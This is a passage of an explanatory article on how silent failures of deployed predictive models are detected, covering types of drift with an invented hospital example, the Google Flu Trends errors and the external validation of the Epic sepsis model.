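# Who noticed when deployed predictive models failed silently, and how they found out

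## What it means for a deployed model to fail silently

A predictive model is a formula or program, fitted to past records, that estimates something not yet known, such as whether a patient will get worse overnight or what a house will sell for in six months. It is deployed once an organisation starts using its outputs in practice. Developers usually stop updating the model at about that point. The conditions reflected in its training records keep changing, but the model keeps returning numbers in the same format and at the same speed, whether or not they are still accurate.

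The vendor builds the model. The operator, sometimes the same firm, runs it and acts on its outputs. The users are the people who read the outputs in their daily work, such as nurses or probation officers. In the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" is roughly the vendor and a "deployer" roughly the operator, while "operator" covers both, plus importers and distributors. Terms are not settled elsewhere either. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call the field's common terminology "nascent" in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST.

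### Scoring predictions once the outcome is known

Nobody can tell from one patient whether a risk estimate of 60% was right. Over many patients somebody can, by pairing the stored outputs with outcome data, meaning records of what actually happened. Take an invented hospital whose model estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating within a day. To keep the arithmetic short, the model gives only two scores, and the higher one sets off an alert. In its first month it scores 1,000 patients:

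| Risk score | Patients | Deteriorated | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 80 | 720 |
| 60% (alert) | 200 | 120 | 80 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 120 out of 200, or 60%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. This model is perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the patients with a 10% score deteriorated and 60% of those with a 60% score did.

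The third measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. The table contains 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. The deteriorating patient had the higher score in 120 × 720 = 86,400 of them, and the scores tied in 67,200. Adding half the ties gives an AUC of (86,400 + 33,600) / 160,000 = 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

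AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can keep a good AUC while its predicted risks are badly wrong. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its outputs by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but would lead to advice against advanced surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case, a test of two heart-disease models on two million British patients. The AUCs were 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, so comparing AUCs alone would have slightly favoured NICE Framingham, even though it overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% cut-off, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment,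 compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change after training in the inputs, in the outcomes, or in the relation between them, that makes a model less accurate. With X for the inputs and Y for the outcome, *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) writes their joint distribution in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)\,P(X) = P(X|Y)\,P(Y)$$

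In each kind of drift, one of these factors changes while another stays fixed. The invented hospital can go through all three, starting from the table above each time.

Suppose first that a new clinic across town takes half the high-risk patients, and lower-risk patients fill the beds. This is a change in the inputs, P(X), called covariate shift. The hospital now has 900 patients with the low score and 100 with the high one. A given patient's risk has not changed, so 90 of the low-score patients and 60 of the high-score patients deteriorate, and both scores remain correct. AUC still falls to 0.68, because the new mix of patients is harder to sort by risk.

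Suppose instead that deterioration falls from 200 to 100 cases per 1,000 patients, while the patients who do deteriorate look just as they did before. Only P(Y) has changed (label shift). As before, 60% of deteriorating patients and 10% of the others get the high score, which makes 60 correct alerts and 90 false ones. AUC stays at 0.75, but the positive predictive value drops to 40%, so only 40% of patients with a score of "60%" now deteriorate.

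Last, suppose the same patients arrive as in the first month, but a new treatment halves the risk of those with the high score. This is concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X). The model sends its usual 200 alerts, but only 60 are correct.

| Per 1,000 patients | Alerts | Deteriorations predicted | Deteriorations observed | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
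| First month | 200 | 200 | 200 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Inputs change | 100 | 150 | 150 | 60% | 0.68 |
| Outcome becomes rarer | 150 | 175 | 100 | 40% | 0.75 |
| Relation changes | 200 | 200 | 140 | 30% | 0.63 |

Without outcome data, the hospital can fill in only the columns for alerts and predicted deteriorations. Those columns change most when both scores are still correct, and don't change when the model is at its worst. The invented numbers exaggerate the contrast, but part of the pattern can be proved. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, Van Amsterdam (2024) proves that a change in outcome frequency alone leaves AUC unchanged, and that a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated when only the mix of inputs changes. He expects the first situation mostly in diagnosis and the second mostly in prognosis. Consistent with this, in 1,170 validation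 studies of 342 heart-disease models, the change in AUC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, although only 11 of the models were diagnostic and he calls the test limited.

Real models tend to fit poorly on types of cases that were rare in the training data, and a change in inputs can make such cases much more common. A shift in the inputs may therefore be harmless or serious, and it is impossible to tell which from the inputs alone.

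Hospitals provide many real examples of what makes a model fail. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, list a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that lost accuracy when the hospital switched its record-keeping software, which subtly changed how the same measurements were recorded. New American billing codes for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, nearly tripled the recorded number of severe cases almost overnight. A model of heart-disease risk in England lost its calibration as more people took statins.

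A deployed model's performance often declines too little for its users to notice. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained models on intensive-care records from 2008–2010 and tested them on patients up to 2019. The largest drop was in predicting sepsis, where AUC fell by 0.090. For 100 consecutive admissions, 11 of them with sepsis, that meant one more missed case, which a doctor on the ward would be unlikely to notice from experience.

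### Silent failures and what resembles them

A silent failure is a loss of accuracy while outputs keep arriving in their usual form, with no error message. Ordinary software monitoring covers matters such as whether a service is available, how fast it responds and how many errors it produces. A model can pass all those checks and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse, as Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. A noisy failure, by contrast, is one that people meet directly in their work. If the invented model put 600 of 1,000 patients on alert, the nurses would know by the end of the shift. (The vendor might not. Its dashboard would show a healthy service, so a failure can be noisy on the ward and silent at head office.)

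Some models fail without any change over time, because they never worked in the place that adopted them. External validation, which tests a finished model on data from a place or period that its builders did not use, can reveal this. The list by Finlayson and colleagues includes a model for rheumatoid arthritis that had an AUC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital.

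Other models have contained a coding error since launch. An engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) described a code change in which someone had flipped two variables. Training accuracy was still high. Someone caught the error by luck in code review, and the engineer thought it would have been "impossible to discover" after deployment.

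How a model fails affects which checks will reveal the problem. If a model has drifted, comparing its performance with last year's will show the decline. The same comparison shows no decline for a model that never suited its hospital, because it has performed equally poorly every year, or for one with a coding error present since launch. Researchers who validate the published formula may also miss the coding error and find that the formula works well, because the fault is in the installed software.

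Real cases can involve more than one kind of failure. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches, relied too heavily on seasonal patterns and also got worse over time. The Epic sepsis model, a hospital warning tool, may have drifted, or it may never have fitted some of the hospitals that used it, or both. The Dutch justice inspectorate found in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") that OxRec, a Dutch probation tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, had software errors from its launch in 2018 and used outdated data from a different population.

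### Five moments in the life of a failure

Accounts of failed models often treat five separate moments as one. Suppose the failure begins in January, when the new treatment reaches the invented hospital. The first sign comes in March, when a nurse remarks that patients on alert keep turning out fine, though she may put it down to luck. Recognition, which is "noticing" in the strict sense, comes in September, when an analyst matches scores to patient records and concludes that the model has lost accuracy. The hospital corrects the model in November. Disclosure comes the next summer, when the public learns of the failure from a journal article.

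A reader who has only the article will probably credit its authors with the discovery and date it to the summer, although an analyst had the answer the previous September and a nurse had a hint of it in March. In other cases, a journalist may publish before the operator recognises the failure, and the failure may never be corrected.

A silent failure may never be disclosed, or may be disclosed only in part. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues ran focus groups with 37 people who build or run such systems. One participant, from an e-commerce company, recalled that a data filter had wrongly excluded a quarter of the company's data, and that the team noticed "after a few months". The public knows about this fault only because researchers asked, and the company has not been named.

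### What anyone needs in order to notice

To recognise a silent failure, a person or organisation needs the model's outputs, the outcomes, something to compare them with, a reason to look, and the standing to act.

Detecting a silent failure requires a dated record of the model's output for each case. An operator can keep one. A patient usually sees what the staff did but not the score behind it, and an outside researcher typically depends on the operator for access to the records.

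Outcomes are harder to monitor. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that they are often late or incomplete. Nobody can fully score an estimate of reoffending within two years, for example, until the two years are up. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. If nurses successfully treat every patient the model flags, few of those patients deteriorate, and the hospital's figures look just like they would after concept drift, even though the scores were right. Some of the teams that Leest and colleagues interviewed avoid this problem by not acting on the predictions for a small share of cases. Others could not do this because of regulation or business risk.

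Even when an operator has both outputs and outcomes, a performance figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. A positive predictive value of 30% is a sharp decline for the invented hospital, but clinicians who use ADNEX at the often recommended 10% threshold accept up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. The operator can compare the figure with the model's earlier results, an external validation, or independent reference data, meaning outcome data that someone other than the operator collected and that the model did not influence. The comparison also requires enough cases. In their article on calibration, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. The invented hospital had 200 deteriorations in its first month but would have had 140 after the new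 treatment, so it would have needed to wait for more.

A silent failure by definition gives nobody a reason to look, so the reason has to come from elsewhere, perhaps a scheduled check, a financial loss, or a colleague's unease. One practitioner told Leest and colleagues, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to make detection less dependent on chance by setting up a process for frontline staff to flag suspected shifts and a committee to review them formally.

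Standing to act matters for noticing a failure as well as for repairing it. Naveed and colleagues tie effective monitoring to clearly assigned responsibilities, proper escalation channels and an organisation's ability to act on what it detects. If the invented nurse cannot get anyone to pull the records, her first sign of a failure goes unconfirmed. Standing and evidence can also belong to different organisations. A national statistics office may have excellent outcome data but no authority over the model, while the operator has the authority but may wait years for outcome data of its own.

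## Comparison with official data: Google Flu Trends

From November 2008, Google Flu Trends published estimates of flu activity in the United States, calculated from what people typed into Google's search engine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, measured the same quantity from doctors' reports and published its figures one to two weeks later. Google controlled the model, but both sets of figures were online, so anyone could check the model's estimates by subtracting the CDC's figures from them.

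Google Flu Trends estimated a CDC figure, the percentage of visits to a network of doctors and clinics in which the patient had an influenza-like illness, meaning a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or a sore throat. The CDC's figures are a clear example of independent reference data because Google did not collect them and its estimates do not affect how a clinic counts its feverish patients. The invented hospital has no such figures, since its nurses act on the model's alerts.

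Independent data can be wrong in the same direction as the model. Oremus (2013), in the Slate article *Google Flu Trends Says We're Having the Worst Season on Record*, suggests that news of an early flu season in the winter of 2003–04 may have sent people who did not have flu both to their doctors and to Google. A scare like that raises both the official figures and the model's estimates, so comparing them will not reveal the error.

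### From 50 million searches to one percentage

Five Google employees and one CDC scientist built the model, as Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe. They took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and calculated, for each week and region, what share of all searches each query made up. Then they tested every query separately to see how closely its share had followed the CDC's figures in nine regions. They ranked the queries by this score and added them up from the top, checking the total against data they had held back. The fit was best with 45 queries. The last step was a single equation:

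$$\text{logit}(I(t)) = \alpha\,\text{logit}(Q(t)) + \varepsilon$$

I(t) is the share of doctor visits in week t that are for flu-like illness, Q(t) is the share of searches that used one of the 45 queries, ε is the error, and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). The team estimated α from 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions). For 42 later weeks that they had not used to estimate α, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

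This procedure could select queries that had nothing to do with flu. The queries ranked just below the top 45 included some about high school basketball, a winter sport, and the fit dropped steeply after the 81st query, "oscar nominations". The chosen 45 all appeared related to flu, but the model still depended on sick people continuing to search as they had between 2003 and 2007, and on healthy people not starting to make the same searches. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic among healthy people might produce "exaggerated estimates", and wrote that the system was not meant to replace traditional surveillance.

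### The missed wave of 2009

The model's first serious failure came in 2009, when it underestimated the spring wave of H1N1 ("swine flu"), which spread through the United States from April, outside the normal flu season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured how far the share of visits that were for flu-like illness rose above its usual seasonal level. Summed over the weeks of the wave, the excess was 10.3 percentage points in the CDC's data and 0.3 in Google's. Google's estimates for New York City hardly changed, although the wave there was larger than any other epidemic of the decade.

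Olson, who worked at New York City's health department, and his colleagues write that health officials and local surveillance networks noticed the mismatch as soon as the virus had spread. They had their own data to compare with, such as New York's count of emergency-room visits, which runs about one day behind events.

Google launched a rebuilt model on 24 September 2009. Almost two years later, a team from Google and the CDC published a full account, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011). It reported that the original model's correlation with the CDC's figures had been only 0.29 during the first wave of the 2009 pandemic. Nearly half of that model's search volume concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people searched for these less during the pandemic than the level of illness would have suggested,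 an example of concept drift. The new model used about 160 queries instead of about 40, and most of its search volume came from queries about flu symptoms.

Cook and colleagues nevertheless concluded that both models had performed well before and during the pandemic. The original model's correlation was 0.91 over March to December 2009 as a whole. But correlation, like AUC, stays the same if every estimate is doubled. Their other measure, the root mean square error, does depend on scale, and it had tripled. Olson and colleagues object to relying on correlation for this reason, as they often found values above 0.90 in periods when Flu Trends was far too high or far too low.

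After the rebuild, Google also replaced its published history with the new model's estimates for past years. The new model was fitted to data that included the spring wave, so it reproduced the national figures for that wave well, and the failure disappeared from the main record. Keith Winstein, then a computer science graduate student at MIT, reported in *The 2012–2013 Divergence of Google Flu Trends* (2013) that Google declined to share the original figures for 2008–09. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*) eventually found the old model's results in a file that Google had labelled as the new model's, and needed an archived copy of the website to confirm what they were. Without a dated record of the original outputs, outsiders could no longer check how the model had performed while it was in use.

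*Google Disease Trends*, Google's 2013 account of the model's errors by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, put the largest national error between the launch and the 2012–13 season at 1.13 percentage points. But according to numbers that Lazer and colleagues recovered, the old model's estimate for the week of 20 September 2009, just before Google switched models, was 1.46%, while the CDC's figure was 4.22%. That error was about 2.8 points, so the 1.13-point maximum seems to hold only for the rewritten historical estimates.

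### An error of 1.1 points, or of 64%

The rebuilt model's record error came in the week of 1 January 2012, when the CDC's figure was 1.74% and Google's was 2.86%. Google's estimate was 64% too high, but the difference was only 1.12 percentage points (Google's 1.13 presumably comes from unrounded figures). The difference in points was small because the winter was mild and the CDC's figure was low. The 2009 pandemic had peaked at 7.7%.

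Copeland and colleagues counted in points. With an average error of 0.30 points since the launch, they judged that the 2009 model had "performed quite well" in the years that followed. Lazer and colleagues divided the same errors by the CDC's figure and concluded that the trouble had started well before the winter of 2012–13. The table below, calculated from the figures in Google's paper, shows how the two measures rank the weeks. (The paper misprints the date of the third row as 30 December 2013.)

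| Week beginning | CDC | Google | Error in points | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2012 | 1.74% | 2.86% | 1.12 | 64% |
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 1.83 | 30% |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 3.97 | 85% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 5.78 | 133% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 6.04 | 134% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 5.19 | 123% |

Measured in percentage points, the model's error in the second-to-last week of 2012 was the largest in its published history. Its relative error that week was less than half that of the first week of January 2012. Neither measure suits every purpose. Relative error exaggerates trivial misses in summer, when the CDC figure might be 1% and a miss of half a point counts as a 50% error, though no health department would change its vaccine order because of it.

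A simple check is to count how often the model's estimates were too high. Lazer and colleagues found that they were too high in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Even if all eight exceptions fell in the first year, the estimates were too high in 44 of that year's 52 weeks, compared with about 26 for an unbiased model. These counts should be discounted somewhat, because errors in neighbouring weeks tend to be similar and the starting date appears to have been chosen with hindsight. Still, the bias was strong enough to detect by August 2012, before the disastrous 2012–13 season began.

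Copeland and colleagues also write that the timing of a season's start and peak mattered most, and that the size of the estimates was secondary. The 2011–12 estimates were poor on timing too. Olson and colleagues calculated that Flu Trends put the start of the national season eight weeks too early that winter and again in 2012–13, when it also put the peak three weeks too late.

### When a simple alarm would have gone off

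If Google had raised an alarm whenever the error was larger than any before it, the threshold in the winter of 2012–13 would have been 1.13 points. Google's finished estimate for the week of 23–29 December, available on Sunday 30 December, was 7.9%. The CDC published its own figure of 5.6% on Friday 4 January, as reported that day in *US flu activity continues to rise sharply* (CIDRAP News, 2013). The difference was 2.3 points, about twice the old record. This simple rule would have raised the alarm by 4 January, 40 days before the journal Nature reported the error on 13 February.

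The CDC's first figures are provisional, which is a reason to distrust an alarm that depends on them. *Week 52 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch, 2013) noted that the figures for several regions had changed substantially within a week because the first version was incomplete. In this case, the CDC's figure later rose from 5.6% to 6.07%, still below the 6.77% needed to cancel the alarm. The holidays had probably made the gap between Google's estimate and the CDC's look smaller. The CDC's official weekly report, *2012-2013 Influenza Season Week 52 ending December 29, 2012*, attributes part of the week's increase in the percentage of visits for flu to people making fewer routine visits at Christmas.

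A stricter threshold would have delayed the alarm by only a week. On 11 January the CDC published a figure of 4.3% for the next week of data, for which Google had estimated 8.6%. The error of 4.3 points was larger than the 2.8 points of September 2009, and the relative error of 100% was well above the 64% of January 2012. A rule based on the full history of errors, or on relative error, would therefore have raised an alarm on 11 January, 33 days before Nature's report.

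An alarm of this kind shows that the two figures disagree, but not why. People who saw the gap that January interpreted it differently. Shaman and colleagues, who used Google's estimates in their own flu forecasts, wrote on 4 January that heavy news coverage might have pushed those estimates too high. On 9 January Oremus wrote that the gap might be an early warning of an exceptional epidemic. A Google spokeswoman told him that, apart from the first wave of 2009, the model had continued to match the CDC's data about as well as before. In an interview for *More On Google Flu Trends* (2013), broadcast by the Boston radio station WBUR on 15 January, Winstein said it was too soon to tell "whether Google is wrong or just prescient".

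The hesitation is understandable, because the appeal of Flu Trends was that it ran ahead of the CDC. But Google's estimate for a given week was meant to match the CDC's figure for that same week, only sooner. On 11 January the two figures had also moved in opposite directions, with the CDC's falling from 5.6% to 4.3% while Google's rose from 7.9% to 8.6%. By 26 January Winstein had drawn a chart showing a gap of 6.3 percentage points, titled *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* (Winstein, 2013).

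By the time Nature's report appeared, outsiders had been discussing the gap in public for five weeks. It is not known when Google's engineers recognised it. Copeland and colleagues write only that they observed the overestimate during the season, so the publication dates don't establish who noticed first.

### What Google already had in place

According to Copeland and colleagues, Google evaluated Flu Trends after every flu season and ran "spike detectors" on the search data. These compared the latest count for each flu-related query with the range expected from past variation, and removed sharp surges that did not appear to come from illness. News coverage could cause such surges. When Flu Trends launched, the New York Times printed one of the queries the model used, and searches for it rose immediately.

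Google's engineers had known since 2008 that most search surges caused by news last three to seven days, and they built the detectors for surges of that length. In the winter of 2012–13 the surge lasted the whole season, which the detectors were not designed to handle. Making them wait longer might not have helped, because in search data alone, months of unusually heavy searching for flu symptoms look the same as a severe epidemic. Removing every such surge would have made Flu Trends miss the epidemics it was meant to find. Telling the two apart required doctors' reports, which were already available online.

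The yearly evaluation used the CDC's data, so it could in principle have caught the problem in the summer of 2012, but Google concluded that the model did not need changing. Cook and colleagues had written in 2011 that Google would keep updating its models every year to allow for changes in behaviour, "should they occur", but Google made only one update before the failure, in September 2009. According to Winstein, the company preferred not to retrain a model that was still performing well and wanted to minimise human influence on it.

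Retraining would have removed only part of the error. Copeland and colleagues later refitted the same kind of model to data from 2003 to 2012 and used it to estimate the same season again. For the worst week, when the CDC's figure was 4.52%, the refitted model's estimate was 8.21% instead of 10.56%. Refitting therefore reduced the error by about two fifths, to 3.7 percentage points, which was more than three times the old record.

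### News coverage or a changed search engine

Google attributed the model's error to heavy news coverage, which it said worried people into searching for flu when they didn't have it. Copeland and colleagues present this explanation first as a hypothesis and, by the end of the paper, as a conclusion. They support it with a chart of news volume against the model's error. The explanation also fits what Ginsberg and colleagues had feared from the start.

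Lazer and colleagues think that Google's own changes to its search engine were at least partly to blame. If the search engine begins to suggest flu remedies to anyone who types "fever", for example, searches for remedies will rise even though no more people are ill, and a model that counts those searches will overestimate flu. On this account, one part of Google caused the drift in another part's model while improving the search engine.

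They raise several objections to the news explanation. Google's chart starts in 2004 but seems to show news coverage only from 2010, which leaves out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu coverage of 2009. Both were probably bigger than anything in 2012–13, and the 2009 model did relatively well in both periods. Relative errors were also already large in 2011–12, before the coverage that is supposed to explain them.

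The comparison with earlier scares is weaker than it looks. Cook and colleagues fitted the rebuilt model to data from September 2003 to May 2008 and from March to September 2009, which included the bird flu scare and the first months of swine flu. Doing well on those scares is poor evidence that the model could withstand a new one. The autumn of 2009 is a fairer test, since the model was running live by then, and its estimates followed the CDC's figures closely. The objection about 2011–12 is much harder to answer, because a burst of news in the winter of 2012–13 cannot have made the estimates too high a year earlier.

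Winstein also found that Google's estimates for France that winter were 72% higher than the French surveillance network's figures, and that its estimates for Japan had diverged too. News coverage in the United States would not explain this, but a change to the search engine might, because it could have affected several countries at once. However, France and Japan may have had flu scares of their own, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

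Both causes could also have contributed, with changes to the search engine inflating the estimates for years and the news adding a surge. Separating their effects would require the weekly counts for each query in the model, but Google never published the list of queries, partly because doing so would have encouraged people to search for them. When Lazer and colleagues tried to ask about inconsistencies in the published data, Google stated on its feedback form that it could not reply.

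In October 2013, more than nine months after the previous season's peak, Google introduced a model that damped surges linked to news coverage and weighted the queries by a different statistical method. Lazer and colleagues found the new estimates too high in 23 of the first 31 weeks, with a peak about 30% above the CDC's. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* (Martin, Xu and Yasui, 2014) reports an excess of only 9% at the peak. Neither paper explains the difference. By either figure, the errors were much smaller than the year before, but because Google had changed two things at once, the improvement does not show that news coverage had caused the earlier errors.

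### A measurement that has to continue

The searches did carry information about flu throughout. What had drifted was mainly the level of the estimates, and Martin and colleagues show how little it took to correct that with official data. They start from the CDC's provisional figure for last week, p, and use Google's estimates, g, only for the change since then:

$$\text{estimate}_i = p_{i-1}\left(1 + 0.65\,\frac{g_i - g_{i-1}}{g_{i-1}}\right)$$

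For the week of 30 December 2012, the CDC's latest figure was 5.6% and Google's estimate had risen from 7.90% to 8.62%, or by 9.1%. The formula gives 5.6 × (1 + 0.65 × 0.091), which is 5.9%. The CDC's final figure was 4.65%, so the corrected estimate was 1.3 points too high, while Google's was 4 points too high. From October 2010 to July 2013, the sum of squared errors was 177.4 for Google's estimates and 12.1 for the corrected ones. Repeating the CDC's provisional figure from the week before would have given 17.0.

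Someone could have made this correction in time, since Martin and colleagues got a factor of 0.66, instead of 0.65, using only data from before the 2012–13 season. But the best factor rose to 1.1 after Google changed its model in 2013, so the correction has to be updated with new CDC data. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) presents a successor from outside Google that combines past flu figures with search data and adjusts as people's searches change. It was more accurate than the last version of Flu Trends. Google discontinued Flu Trends that year. The estimates in the *Google Flu Trends* archive kept by Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, end in August 2015.

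All of these checks and repairs relied on the CDC continuing to collect doctors' reports after a faster and cheaper alternative had arrived. Winstein quotes Larry Brilliant, who co-wrote the original paper, saying on television in May 2009 that Flu Trends "outperforms CDC or WHO's very expensive surveillance system". Brilliant also presented such tools as a less expensive way to know when the flu season begins. He was speaking during the wave that Flu Trends missed. A health agency that had cut its surveillance network in response would have saved money but had no means of seeing that the model had failed.

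Even with the network intact, the estimates could be checked only where official figures existed. The CDC did not publish figures for individual states when Ginsberg and colleagues built the model, so they could test it at state level only in Utah, which supplied its own. Google later published estimates for every state and for 97 cities. Olson and colleagues could check the estimates for New York City because the city counts its own emergency-room visits, and they found a larger overestimate there in 2012–13 than in the country as a whole. They also point out that Google set up Flu Trends only in places that already had good surveillance. Countries without surveillance would have benefited most from search-based estimates, but they would have had no way to tell when the estimates were wrong.

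## Validation by researchers: the Epic sepsis model

Unlike the flu figures, a hospital's risk scores and patient records are confidential. Testing a hospital model requires comparing each patient's score with what happened to that patient. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this for the Epic sepsis model, one of the most widely used prediction models in American medicine.

The model comes from Epic Systems, whose health record software runs in more than half of US hospitals and health systems. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders, into a score from 0 to 100. The software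 recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert to staff, and Epic suggests one between 5 and 8. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

### How an external validation works

No single test can establish whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers validating a sepsis model first have to define a case using patient records. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counted patients who met the CDC's surveillance criteria. They also counted patients who had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of body-wide inflammation and one sign of organ failure within six hours. The definition also has to set a time of onset, so that researchers can check whether the model's prediction came before it.

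Next, the researchers collect the scores the software produced at the time. Recalculating them later could hide installation faults and might use test results that were not yet in the record when the model ran. The Michigan team had stored scores for 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. They excluded stays in which the model could alert staff, because treatment prompted by an alert could have changed the outcomes.

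Then they discard the scores that came too late. Antibiotic orders are among the model's inputs, so the score can rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered antibiotics. An alert at that point is correct but useless. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters, using 77,582 Michigan stays from 2018 to 2020:

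| Scores counted | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before staff ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Judged only on its scores from before those orders, the model did no better than guessing.

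Part of that last drop probably happened just because hospitals know less about a patient early in the stay. A simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The middle row may slightly understate the Epic model's performance. It uses the highest score from each stay, and septic patients typically met the criteria after 5 hours, while the others typically stayed 86 hours and so had many more chances to reach a high score.

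According to Kamran and colleagues, Wong, Otles and colleagues used the cut-off in the middle row. The university's press statement describes the stricter cut-off, at the point when a clinician intervened, but the 2021 result is much closer to the one in the middle row. The last step is to compute the measures.

### Two in three cases missed

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 stays, or 7%. The AUC was 0.63. With the alert threshold set at 6, the published counts are enough to fill in the whole table by subtraction:

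| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value was 12%, or about seven false alerts for every correct one. It did better than chance, since the 6,971 stays it flagged included 843 cases of sepsis, while the same number picked at random would have included about 460. But a nurse who responded to every score of 6 or more would have had to assess 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

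Press reports misreported two of these results. Tech Brew's *Study* (2021) reported that the model was correct only 63% of the time, which confuses AUC with accuracy. In the table, the model classifies about 80% of stays correctly, and a model that never sent an alert would classify about 93% correctly.

The other mistake made the model look worse than it was. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) stated that the model had caught 7% of the patients whose sepsis clinicians had missed. In fact, 183 patients, or 7% of all 2,552 with sepsis, were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. Of the 1,709 patients the model missed, 60% got antibiotics in time, so about 680 did not. The model therefore flagged 183 of roughly 870 patients whose treatment was late. That is about 21%, three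 times the reported share, though it took 38 alerts to find each one.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the set-up "hypothetical" and said that the threshold was too low for doctors and nurses on the ward and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It also said that in live use the model would probably have identified the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

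The set-up was hypothetical in that staff never saw the alerts the researchers counted, but the threshold was real. Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts but missed more than 67% of the cases, and the AUC would still have been 0.63. The first version had fixed weights, so a hospital could adjust when alerts went out and who received them, but could not improve the ranking of patients.

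Epic also pointed out that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs. This was more than Google disclosed about its search queries, but nobody can work out a model's accuracy at a given hospital from the formula alone. The company also cited more favourable results from elsewhere. A preprint from the University of Colorado's health system found the model more accurate than the hospital's existing warning score, and a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Both results could be right without contradicting the AUC of 0.63 in Michigan.

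More fundamentally, Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about how to define sepsis. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. It had set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, a leader of the Michigan study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model therefore predicted sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh nevertheless said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition of onset and timing.

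That concession is fair but doesn't help a hospital much, because a model can score well at predicting what doctors are about to do and still be of little use to them.

### Drift, or a model that never transferred?

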